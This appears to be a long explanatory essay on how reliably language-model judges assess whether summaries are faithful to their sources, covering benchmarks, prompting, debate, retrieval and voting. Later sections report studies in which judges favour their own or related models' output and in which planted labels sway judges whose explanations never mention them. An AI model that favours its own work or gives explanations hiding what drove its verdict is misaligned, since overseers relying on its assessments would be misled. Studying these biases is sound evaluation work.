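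| | Summary says 1998 | Summary says 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| **Article says 1998** | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| **Article says 2001** | Unfaithful | Faithful |
| **Article gives no year** | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |

The bottom row tests whether the judge is more likely to pass an unsupported claim when it matches the model's knowledge. If the judge passes "1998" more often than "2001", the difference can't come from the article, which supports neither. The two faithful cells test whether the judge is more likely to reject a supported claim when it contradicts that knowledge. The judge should accept "2001" with the altered article as often as "1998" with the original.

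The same test needs a second set of articles about firms that the model doesn't know, with the years changed in the same way. Suppose the judge passes 40% of the true additions and 10% of the false ones for well-known companies, but 15% and 12% for unknown firms. The effect of belief would then be

(40 − 10) − (15 − 12) = 27 points

Subtracting the second difference removes effects of the editing itself, such as one year looking more typical than another.

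The prompt would have to specify that true additions still count as unfaithful, or the result would be as ambiguous as the 19 errors above. The summaries should include both copied wording and paraphrases, because GPT-5's success and GPT-5.2's difficulties suggest that the effect depends on how much interpretation the task requires. Recording the factuality verdict too would show whether the altered article leads the judge to rate 2001 as Google's true founding date.

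The test wouldn't need to be very large. If a judge wrongly rejected 5% of faithful summaries when the articles were original and 15% when they were altered, 200 articles of each kind would be enough to measure the 10-point difference to within about 6 points. The articles would have to be edited carefully, though. If an edit changed Google's founding to 2001 but left in a mention of its tenth birthday in 2008, the article would contradict itself, and the judge could have a good reason to reject the summary.

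## What examples, reasoning, size and retrieval change

A vanilla judge may go wrong because it misunderstood the task, had no room to reason or couldn't recall a fact. Qi and colleagues tried to separate these causes by seeing which errors disappeared when they gave the judge three labelled examples, told it to think step by step, swapped in larger models or supplied extra information. These changes did little to improve GPT-4o's total score on FHSumBench, but they changed which summaries it got wrong.

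### The Scotland case

One test article describes a health study that is recruiting 50,000 people in Scotland, including people whom researchers had surveyed as Aberdeen schoolchildren in 1962. The summary reports the invitation and adds "home nation of the United Kingdom" after the word Scotland. The phrase is true but the article doesn't contain it, so the correct verdict is unfaithful and factual. GPT-4o gave these answers:

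| Version of the judge | Faithful | Factual |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | No | No |
| With three examples | Yes | Yes |
| With chain of thought | Yes | Yes |
| **Correct answer** | No | Yes |

Each version got exactly one field right. The vanilla judge gave no reasons, but the chain of thought shows where the phrase got lost:

1. GPT-4o listed the main points of the article.
2. It restated the summary and left out the phrase about the United Kingdom.
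3. It checked faithfulness, found that the summary described the invitation accurately, and criticized only omissions, such as the leader of the study.
4. It turned to factuality, quoted the phrase for the first time and called it "factual but irrelevant".
5. It concluded that nothing in the summary deviated from the article.

GPT-4o's reasoning mentioned the phrase only after completing the check that the phrase should have failed, and it didn't return to that check. The output recognized the phrase as true, so neither careless reading nor missing knowledge explains the error. Written reasoning isn't always an accurate record of how a model reached its verdict, but here it is at least consistent with the verdict.

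### GPT-4o under three prompts

The published class accuracies imply these numbers of correct labels for GPT-4o on FHSumBench:

| Prompt | Factual hallucinations (501) | Non-factual hallucinations (410) | Clean summaries (425) | All (1,336) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 203 | 389 | 215 | 807 |
| Three examples | 236 | 363 | 203 | 802 |
| Chain of thought | 109 | 387 | 312 | 808 |

The examples were one summary from each class, with its two labels and no explanation. They clarified what "true" means in each field, which the vanilla prompt leaves ambiguous. GPT-4o's total hardly changed, so the ambiguity probably caused few of its mistakes.

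The examples made GPT-4o a little more likely to accept additions. It correctly labelled 33 more of the true ones but 26 fewer of the false ones. The shift was larger on M-XSum, the set of real machine-written summaries. There, GPT-4o correctly labelled 48 of the 70 factual hallucinations, up from 35, and 592 of the 842 non-factual ones, down from 707.

Chain of thought had a bigger effect on FHSumBench. GPT-4o caught 94 fewer factual hallucinations and passed 97 more clean summaries, and its total number of correct judgments rose by one. It had become less likely to report a hallucination, but no better at telling faithful summaries from unfaithful ones.

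The false additions are an exception, because GPT-4o labelled almost as many of them correctly as before. In the newsroom with 900 clean summaries, 60 true additions and 40 false ones, GPT-4o with chain of thought would mislabel about 239 of the clean summaries instead of 445. It would still label 38 of the 40 false additions correctly, but only 13 of the 60 true additions, down from 24. Chain of thought is therefore better for an editor who worries only about false statements, but not for one who wants to know about everything the article doesn't support.

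### Which models benefit from examples

Llama3-8B improved much more. It labelled 511 summaries correctly with the vanilla prompt, 527 with chain of thought and 627 with three examples. With the examples, it correctly labelled 80 more factual hallucinations and 70 more non-factual ones, but 34 fewer clean summaries, so overall it became better at telling the categories apart. The definitions alone were apparently not enough to convey the task. Even with examples, the model labelled 180 fewer summaries correctly than GPT-4o did with the vanilla prompt.

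Qi and colleagues conclude that examples help smaller models more than larger ones, but their figures for the Qwen2.5 family support this only loosely. Three examples raised the total scores of the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models but lowered those of the other five, including the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Examples worked better in a test that covered only faithfulness. Seo and colleagues put nine examples in the prompt, three for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". All but one of the language models improved, and OpenAI's o1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7 in macro-averaged F1. Other sets of examples gave similar results.

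Those examples included worked reasoning, whereas the ones in the FHSumBench prompt had only labels. The task was also simpler because the models didn't have to judge truth. Either difference could explain why o1 improved and GPT-4o didn't. The examples came from other datasets, so anyone can reuse them on a new article.

### Labelled summaries of the same article

Examples can bring much larger gains when they concern the same article as the summary being judged. Tamber and colleagues call this method FaithJudge. The judge is given nine of the ten annotated summaries of a FaithBench article and then assesses the tenth. In the nine examples, the hallucinated words are marked, labelled and linked to the relevant part of the article.

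The table compares balanced accuracy under FaithJudge with each model's best result from three zero-shot prompts:

| Judge | Best zero-shot prompt | FaithJudge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 68.8% | 84.0% | +15.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% | +13.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.6% | 77.5% | +10.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 64.3% | 73.2% | +8.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.9% | 71.9% | +14.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9% | 60.8% | −0.1 |

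o3-mini-high caught more hallucinations and raised only slightly more false alarms when the prompt included more annotated summaries. With all nine annotated summaries, it flagged 322 of the 396 unfaithful summaries and passed 176 of the 203 faithful ones.

The annotations probably help because different systems make errors on the same passage. Suppose several summaries of the Elm Street library article claim that the council closed the library to save money, and annotators have marked the claim as unsupported each time. A judge given those annotations can reject the claim in the next summary without searching the article for a motive. On the news summaries in RAGTruth, which are less contested than FaithBench's, the same method raised o3-mini-high's balanced accuracy by only 4.6 points, from 80.3% to 84.9%.

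A vanilla judge has no such labels. To produce them, somebody must read the article and annotate several summaries of it, which is more work than checking one summary. The method therefore suits a leaderboard, where new models keep summarizing the same articles, but not a newspaper that publishes new articles every day.

True additions remained a problem even with this help. In a separate test, o3-mini-high could choose "benign" as a third label. It labeled only 10 of the 84 benign summaries as benign, 51 as consistent and 23 as unwanted. Tamber and colleagues went back to two labels for their leaderboard.

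### Reasoning in newer judges

Models have become much better at reasoning since GPT-4o came out in 2024, but this has helped only a little with checking claims against a document. Seo and colleagues compared two open models with versions trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. The reasoning version of Llama-3.3-70B had a macro F1 of 81.7, compared with 78.1 for the ordinary version, and the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B had 82.9, compared with 81.2. They also trained a small checker that could either answer directly or reason first, and it was equally accurate either way.

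*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested ten leading commercial models on 2,700 claims from nine datasets. Asking for free-form reasoning before the verdict raised balanced accuracy by about 0.4 points. The older half, from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained as much as the newer half, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of these models already reason before they answer, so asking them to do so may add little.

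These gains are far smaller than those on syllogisms or on the test with swapped references. To check most claims in a summary, a model has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim rather than work through a long deduction, and it can often do that without writing out its reasoning.

Reasoning seems more useful for judging truth. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes HaluCheck, a benchmark in which models look for false statements in short texts without any source document. Five Qwen3 models located false statements more accurately and corrected them better with their "thinking" mode on than with it off. One text linked Samsung's television service to the webOS operating system. With thinking on, a model recalled that webOS belongs to LG and that Samsung uses Tizen, and caught the error it had missed with thinking off. This fits the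 finding by Calderon and colleagues that reasoning helps a model reach facts it has stored but can't recall directly.

Thinking can't supply a fact that the model never stored. Another part of HaluCheck consists of encyclopedia-style descriptions of things that don't exist, and models can answer "uncertain". With thinking on, the Qwen3 models answered "uncertain" less often and called the text a hallucination more often. Those verdicts were right only because everything in that part of the test was invented. If it had also included real but obscure people and places, the same confidence could have produced false alarms.

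### Making models argue

A judge may miss an error because it never looks for a reason to reject the summary. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, noticed that models told that a summary was unfaithful could often find a real error that they had otherwise missed. They built a method around this, called MADISSE:

1. Four copies of a model receive the document and the summary. Two start from the position that the summary is faithful and two from the position that it is unfaithful, whatever the truth.
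2. Each copy argues its case, reads the others' arguments and may change its mind. The debate lasts up to three rounds and stops early if all four agree.
3. If they still disagree, several further copies read the arguments in different orders and decide by majority vote.

The method uses no outside information, but judging one summary can take a dozen or more responses. The table shows its balanced accuracy with Llama3-70B. The meeting and interview summaries come from TofuEval, and the CNN and BBC summaries come from AggreFact.

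| Method | Meetings | Interviews | CNN | BBC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct verdict | 68.2 | 56.2 | 60.2 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Chain of thought | 68.5 | 58.8 | 63.3 | 68.2 | 64.7 |
| Majority of several runs | 69.1 | 61.1 | 62.6 | 68.9 | 65.4 |
| Debate without assigned positions | 69.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Debate with assigned positions | 75.1 | 66.6 | 66.9 | 75.1 | 70.9 |
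| Three separate debates, all copies vote | 78.1 | 69.3 | 69.1 | 73.6 | 72.5 |

Debate alone added 2.5 points to the average, and assigning positions added another 5. Without assigned positions, the copies presumably started with similar opinions and had little to argue about.

The debates found more errors but also raised more false alarms. A judge that misses most errors can improve its balanced accuracy by flagging errors more often, so part of the gain may again come from a change of threshold. On the CNN summaries, balanced accuracy rose from 63.3% with chain of thought to 66.9% with debate, but Krippendorff's alpha for agreement with the human labels went from 0.35 to 0.34. A single judge with stricter instructions would be a fairer baseline for debate than one with ordinary instructions.

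The baseline was also low. On the same collection of meeting summaries, the four larger models that Tamber and colleagues tested scored between 68.8% and 83.4% with one response each. A better prompt or a newer model may therefore help as much as a debate, with much less computation.

A version that takes less computation has one model argue both sides within a single response. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, this lowered the balanced accuracy of the older models by 1.0 point and raised that of the newer ones by 0.6. Warning the judges that they had been overconfident in the past did no more for accuracy, but it reduced the gap between their stated confidence and their actual accuracy by about 4 points, which makes it easier to decide which verdicts a person should recheck.

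Debate can't settle some disagreements because the summary is ambiguous and neither answer is right. One summary mentions "US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This is faithful if it refers separately to his comments on climate change and to Brexit, but unfaithful if it means he commented on both. Linguists working with Koupaee and colleagues found ambiguities that could change the verdict in 131 of 770 sentences from the meeting summaries.

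Removing the ambiguous sentences raised the balanced accuracy of a single verdict from 75.6% to 82.6%, and that of the debate from 79.7% to 87.5%. Both gains were larger than the 4-point difference between the two methods. A model that read the arguments identified ambiguity with 71.4% balanced accuracy, compared with 59.3% for a model that had only a list of ambiguity types.

### Larger models

The Qwen2.5 family comes in seven sizes, which makes it possible to vary the size of the judge and keep most other things similar. The vanilla results on FHSumBench imply these numbers of correct labels:

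| Parameters | Factual hallucinations (501) | Non-factual hallucinations (410) | Clean summaries (425) | All (1,336) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 72 | 53 | 210 | 335 |
| 1.5 billion | 161 | 222 | 229 | 612 |
| 3 billion | 21 | 410 | 5 | 436 |
| 7 billion | 169 | 374 | 269 | 812 |
| 14 billion | 205 | 324 | 281 | 810 |
| 32 billion | 95 | 398 | 347 | 840 |
| 72 billion | 92 | 386 | 323 | 801 |

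Accuracy stopped improving with size at about 7 billion parameters. The 72-billion model labelled slightly fewer summaries correctly than the 7-billion one. The two largest models were better than the 14-billion one at labelling false additions and clean summaries, but they correctly labelled fewer than half as many true additions.

Qi and colleagues suspect that larger models rely more on what they learned in training. This would explain the pattern, since a model that has learned more facts could accept more additions that are true but missing from the source. But the class accuracies don't show whether the larger models accepted these additions or labeled them false. There is also only one model of each size, so a quirk in the training of the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models could be responsible instead.

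Size appears to matter more when the task requires factual knowledge. On HaluCheck's English texts about real subjects, Qwen3 scored 53.8% with 8 billion parameters, 58.1% with 14 billion and 61.8% with 235 billion. GPT-5.4 scored 71.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.9%. An "uncertain" answer earned half credit.

A more expensive model helps less when the judge only has to compare a text with its source. In the RAGTruth test by Liu and colleagues, Perplexity's Decider matched GPT-6 Sol's balanced accuracy at less than a hundredth of the cost. GPT-6 Sol was about 4 points better at finding contradictions within a text, which required relating different parts of the text to each other.

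### Retrieval as a contrast

A judge with retrieval is no longer a vanilla judge, but it offers a way to test whether missing facts cause the errors. Qi and colleagues tried three versions:

- *Knowledge retrieval* adds descriptions of the people, places and organisations in the summary to the prompt.
- *Concurrent retrieval* splits the summary into claims. For each claim, it fetches the closest passage of the article and the closest description.
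- *Reflection retrieval* also works claim by claim, but it fetches the passage first. It then asks the model what is still missing and searches the descriptions for that.

GPT-4o had written the descriptions itself, so when it was also the judge, retrieval gave it little new information. Retrieval mainly added information the model could already generate to the prompt when it was needed.

This was enough in the Scotland case, where both claim-by-claim versions isolated the claim that Scotland is a home nation of the United Kingdom and labelled it a factual hallucination. Knowledge retrieval, which left the summary whole, labelled it faithful and true. Splitting the summary may have helped as much as retrieval, since a phrase is hard to skip once it is a separate claim.

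Over all of FHSumBench, GPT-4o's gains were modest:

| Method | Factual hallucinations (501) | Non-factual hallucinations (410) | Clean summaries (425) | All (1,336) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 203 | 389 | 215 | 807 |
| Knowledge retrieval | 125 | 399 | 290 | 814 |
| Concurrent retrieval | 239 | 340 | 203 | 782 |
| Reflection retrieval | 220 | 340 | 278 | 838 |

Reflection retrieval classified 31 more summaries correctly than the vanilla judge, a gain of about 2 percentage points. In the sample of chain-of-thought errors, it also corrected 11 of the 19 cases where GPT-4o had missed a true addition. But with reflection retrieval, the four largest Qwen2.5 models each classified between 10 and 78 fewer summaries correctly.

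On M-XSum, retrieval made GPT-4o much worse at recognizing true additions. Its accuracy on factual hallucinations was 50.0% as a vanilla judge, 32.9% with knowledge retrieval, 2.4% with reflection retrieval and 0% with concurrent retrieval. No whole number out of 70 gives 2.4%, but 1 out of 42 does, so the retrieval runs may have covered fewer summaries.

The difference between the datasets probably comes from the kind of information the summaries add. In FHSumBench, every true addition is a short description of a name, which the judge can retrieve. Real systems also add other facts, which a general description may not mention. The claim-by-claim prompts restrict the judge to the retrieved evidence, so it can easily reject a true statement that it would have recognized from memory, and one claim judged false makes the whole summary non-factual.

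This loss is not visible in the published overall scores. GPT-4o's recall on M-XSum appears to rise from 44.7% with the vanilla prompt to 46.1% with reflection retrieval, but the first figure is averaged over three classes and the second over two. When both are averaged over two classes, recall falls from 67.0% to 46.1%.

Other figures in the paper conflict. GPT-4o's overall recall on FHSumBench with the two claim-by-claim methods can't be obtained by averaging its class accuracies, whichever number of classes one divides by. The 1.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models have identical chain-of-thought results in every column, which is almost certainly a copying error. According to the text, larger models are more accurate on factual hallucinations under reflection retrieval, but the 7-billion model scored 57.1% and the 32-billion model 42.5%.

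Web search is a better test of whether supplying missing facts helps, because it can provide information that no model in the experiment wrote. Qiu and colleagues gave search results to the five Qwen3 models on HaluCheck, which generally helped more than thinking did. The weaker models gained the most, and the stronger ones gained only a little. Even with search, the weaker models could still do worse than the best models without it, partly because they made poor use of incomplete or irrelevant results.

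## How far judges disagree and which summaries they favour

Researchers add examples, reasoning and search results in order to change a judge's verdicts, but verdicts also change for reasons unrelated to the summary. Suppose a judge marks the summary of the Elm Street library article as unfaithful. The word "false" gives no indication of how likely the verdict is to be wrong. The model's score on a benchmark doesn't either, because it is an average over other summaries, usually with another prompt. A user can find out how firm the verdict is by asking again in three ways:

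1. Run the same prompt on the same model.
2. Reword the prompt without changing its meaning.
3. Give the prompt to a different model.

If the answer changes, at least one of the verdicts is wrong, but an answer that stays the same may also be wrong, because a judge that tends to overlook true additions may overlook the same one every time.

### Repeated runs

True-or-false verdicts can be very stable. In a test in *CLEV* (2025), a GPT model judged 100 answers five times each and never changed a verdict, although it often cited different facts in support. But *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that judges were inconsistent with themselves across several text-generation tasks. Part of the difference may come from the answer format, since a rating can shift by a point when a yes-or-no verdict would stay the same.

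Repeating a prompt several times on the same day can also make a verdict look more stable than it is. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, describes earlier runs at temperature 0, at which a model should always pick its most likely token. One test case came out the same way in 9 of 10 runs on one day and the opposite way in all three runs six days later. These models were answering questions, not judging summaries, but nothing suggests that a judge would not drift in the same way.

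### Reworded prompts

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compares two prompts that ask a model to choose the better of two answers. One tells the model it is an impartial judge. The other asks it to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator and lists the steps to follow. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judged 10 questions 20 times with each prompt. The majority verdict was the same under both prompts on 8 questions for GPT-4o-mini and 7 for GPT-4.1-mini. Taking the majority of 20 runs removes much of the random variation, so the wording probably caused most of the differences in verdict. But with only 10 questions, the true rate of agreement for GPT-4.1-mini could be from about 40% to 90%.

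*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording the prompt lowered agreement from near-perfect to fair, and that the judges varied more than human annotators do. "Fair" conventionally means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40, which would be too low for most studies with human annotators.

*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a system that selects a panel of judges for each text. Leaving the list of valid scores out of the prompt changed about 30% of the scores by one point. The paper still calls the system highly robust, because mostly the same judges stayed on the panels. The choice of judges was stable, but a one-point change can still move a summary across the threshold for flagging it.

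Bhat and Varma (2026), whose study *COVERAGE-TRACE* cites, call these rewordings "non-adversarial prompt variations" to distinguish them from deliberate attempts to fool a judge. Tamber and colleagues, by contrast, compared the accuracy of two standard prompts that asked for different things.

### Two judges and 1,000 Bangla summaries

Changing the judge model can have a much larger effect. In *Reliability-Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low-Resource Abstractive Summarization*, Sumit, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to summarize news in Bangla and had two judges check 1,000 of its summaries for hallucinations. GPT-5.2 found none, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found them in 25.5%.

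Five annotators then checked 200 cases without knowing the judges' answers. The judges had agreed on 100 of these and disagreed on the other 100.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries marked as hallucinated, out of 1,000 | 0 | 255 |
| Average faithfulness score, out of 10 | 9.64 | 7.82 |
| Annotators agreed, where the judges agreed | 91% | 95% |
| Annotators agreed, where the judges disagreed | 38% | 84% |
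| Hallucination label matched the annotators' | 41% | 82% |

GPT-5.2 was too lenient. It never flagged a hallucination, so each of its mismatches with the annotators in the last row must be a case where they found one and it did not. The annotators were among the paper's authors, but they judged blind, so they had little opportunity to favour one model.

The 84% comes from a set in which the researchers deliberately included many disputed cases, so it isn't Claude's accuracy on all 1,000 summaries. The true share of hallucinated summaries is also unknown. The paper gives 12.8%, the average of the two judges' rates, but neither judge's verdicts support that figure.

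GPT-5.2's average scores were 1.8 points higher than Claude's for faithfulness but only 0.2 points higher for coverage, meaning how much of the important content a summary includes. Leniency doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of a model family, since GPT-5.4 was much stricter about faithfulness than Claude Opus 4.7 in tests by Valjakka and colleagues. Users therefore need to check how lenient a judge is with their own prompt, language and kind of text.

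### When a new judge changes the winner

Mohammadi's study shows that leniency may raise one model's score more than another's, which would distort a comparison between them. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered three-part questions from reference material that often covered only some of the parts. A model handled a part correctly if it answered from the material alone, or made no claim where the material had no answer. A claim that went beyond the material counted as an error even if it was true, just as a factual hallucination makes a summary unfaithful.

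Two judges assessed the same answers, with these results when the models had no instruction to stay within the material:

| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 correct | Llama 3.1 8B correct | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 44% | +10 (+1 to +19) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30% | 32% | −2 (−11 to +8) |

Haiku appears to be the better model when it is also the judge, but the difference disappears when Sonnet judges. The study has only 30 cases, and the interval for the difference with Haiku as judge barely excludes zero. The result is a reason for caution about comparisons that rest on one judge, but it doesn't show how often they fail.

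Sonnet found added claims in many more of the parts that the material covered than the Haiku judge did, at 56% against 25% for Haiku's answers and 41% against 26% for Llama's. The Haiku judge was therefore lenient towards both models, and more so towards its own answers. This could be self-preference, but the two models also write differently, and Haiku's added claims may have been harder to notice.

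Mohammadi also labelled some of the answers by hand. Both the judge and the human could easily tell whether a part had been answered, but found it hard to decide whether an answer slightly overstated the material, for example when "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". On 30 parts from answers written under a stricter instruction, the Haiku judge agreed with the hand labels on 20 and the stricter Sonnet judge on 22.

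### Separating self-preference from quality

*Self-preference* means that a judge rates its own output higher than equally good output from other models. *Family bias* is the same preference for output from related models, such as an older model from the same developer. A judge that gives its own output high scores doesn't necessarily show self-preference, because the output may be good. Even if it scores its own output higher than people do, it may do the same for every model's output.

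Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human scores to separate these possibilities. In simplified form, their regression is

judge's score = a + b × human score + c (if the judge wrote the text) + d (if a related model wrote it)

Here a is the judge's general leniency, b measures how closely its scores follow the human ones, c is self-preference and d is family bias. In the researchers' simulated example, a is 0, b is 0.8 and c is 0.25. If humans score a text 0.5, the judge scores it 0.40 when an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 when the judge wrote it.

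Suppose that the judge's own texts are poor, with a human score of 0.3, and that the other models' texts have a human score of 0.6. The judge gives its own texts 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.49 and the others 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Self-preference has hidden the whole difference in quality, so the judge's scores look even-handed.

The researchers applied the method to nine models, which responded to 596 prompts, 200 of them from two news summarization datasets, and then judged all the responses. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own output, and judges from the GPT and Claude families also favoured other models in their own family. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1. However, the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so self-preference could determine which ranked higher.

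Mistral Large favoured its own output more on faithfulness than on most other qualities, whereas Llama 3 8B rated its own output too low. Human annotators, however, saw little difference in faithfulness between the models. Most judges favoured their own output less on summaries than on open-ended questions.

These faithfulness estimates depend on human scores that barely separate good responses from bad ones. All three annotators agreed 83% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.15. Alpha can be low when nearly every rating is high, because annotators would then often agree by chance. When the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from unrelated models, the overall pattern of self-preference and family bias changed little.

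### Judges that preferred human summaries

Judges that simply favoured machine-written text would be expected to rate human summaries poorly. Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those of five recent models, using the same five models as judges. Each model rated all six summaries of a document without being told who wrote them. To limit self-preference, the researchers excluded each model's ratings of its own summaries.

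The judges ranked the human summary above a given model's summary 70% to 95% of the time, and human raters did so 66% to 90% of the time. Both groups gave the human summaries higher scores for faithfulness and informativeness. On coherence, the human raters preferred the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The judges' scores for human and model summaries were closer on coherence and conciseness, where several models matched or slightly beat the human summaries.

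Including the models' ratings of their own summaries reduced the human lead on faithfulness but didn't reverse it for any model. It did reverse some close results. On coherence, the human summaries went from 0.02 points ahead of GPT-5.4's to 0.13 points behind. Because GPT-5.4 was only one of the five judges in the new average, it must have been about 0.75 points more favourable to its own summaries than the other four judges were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of that could be general leniency, which this comparison doesn't separate from self-preference.

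Self-preference therefore matters most when two systems have similar scores. Leaving out self-ratings doesn't remove biases that all five judges share, perhaps from similar training. The judges' agreement with human raters makes a large shared bias less likely here, at least about whose summaries are more faithful.

### Can a judge's explanation be trusted?

A judge's explanation can sound convincing even when something else determined its verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this with planted labels in *Faithful or Fabricated?*. A language model wrote two versions of each of 1,000 summaries. The versions were so similar that, when two people compared the same 100 pairs, one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92.

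Five small open models then chose the better summary. In one condition, the first summary had a label attributing it to a language model and the second had a label attributing it to a traditional summarization program. Another condition swapped these labels, and a third used a placebo, a credible-looking badge with no useful information. The table shows how often each judge preferred the first summary out of 1,000 pairs:

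| Judge | No labels | Labels | Labels swapped | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The labels had a large effect, but the judges don't seem to have simply followed them. If they had, swapping the labels should have reversed the preference. However, the paper describes the effect of the swapped labels as negligible in one place and strong in another.

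The explanations changed too, even when the verdict stayed the same. The paper reports an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between the old and new explanations, where 0 means identical. I doubt this figure because, under the paper's formula, it requires a cosine similarity of about −0.5 or lower, which would be very unusual for two comments on the same pair of summaries. By a separate measure, the wording of the explanation moved towards the label in about 43% of these cases for Mistral and 25% to 35% for Llama, but in at most 10% for the other three.

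Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) counted how often a judge openly gave a label as its reason, which Tapwal and colleagues didn't do. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, they used pairs of answers to factual questions and pairs of creative texts. They labelled one text in each pair as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the dates. On the factual answers, the swap changed GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer by 30 percentage points and Llama 3 70B's by 37, but neither model mentioned the dates in any of its explanations. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57% of its explanations, and its rate still changed by 32 points.

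Neither study tested the newest models or plain verdicts on faithfulness. But both show that a user can't rule out an irrelevant influence just because the explanation shows no sign of it.

An explanation is still useful as a claim that someone can check. If a judge objects that the library article gives no reason for the closure, an editor can confirm this by reading the article, whatever led the model to raise the objection. A general comment such as "this summary is more precise" gives the editor much less to check.

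Tapwal and colleagues also had the judge write notes with quotations, score the summaries from those notes alone and only then choose. With this procedure, Gemma called most pairs ties and preferred the first summary 34 times without labels and 39 times with them. Asking it to reason through a list of criteria without first recording evidence worked much less well, as adding labels raised that count from 97 to 680. Ties were the right answer for these near-identical summaries, but the experiment doesn't show whether the note-based procedure would still catch a single wrong date.

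### When a vote helps

Suppose three judges are each right about 80% of summaries and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

Now suppose that all three judges make the same mistake on 15% of the summaries, perhaps because these contain true additions that every judge accepts. The judges are still right 80% of the time overall, so they must be right about 94.1% of the remaining summaries. If their mistakes on those are independent, the majority is right about 99.0% of them, which gives

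0.85 × 99.0% ≈ 84.2%

The vote now adds about 4 points instead of nearly 10. Even a thousand such judges could not exceed 85%, because they would all be wrong about the same 15%.

Voting can also make a weakness worse when each judge is wrong more often than right. If each judge recognises only 40% of true additions as unfaithful, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will recognise only 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 35.2%.

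Asking one model several times removes only the variation between runs. In the *CLEV* test, where the verdict never changed, a vote of five would have taken five times as many model calls for the same result. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend using judges from different model families when no human scores are available, which should reduce family bias. Models from different developers can still share errors. In tests of whether judges could recognise harmful responses, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that averaging several judges didn't correct their systematic failures.

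The judges should also vote without seeing each other's answers. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) shows that a note asserting a problem influences a judge far more than a note asking it to check for one. The effect was smallest, but still substantial, when the note came from another language-model judge. On four of five datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did, so one judge's false alarm could easily lead the next judge to make the same mistake.

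In the Bangla results, GPT-5.2 never reported a hallucination, so requiring both judges to report one would have flagged nothing, and accepting a report from either would have given the same result as using Claude alone. Two judges can also be useful without a vote, if a person reviews the cases on which they disagree. However, when the two judges agreed on the Bangla summaries, the annotators agreed with them about 93% of the time on average. A newsroom that reviewed only the disagreements would miss the cases in which both judges were wrong.
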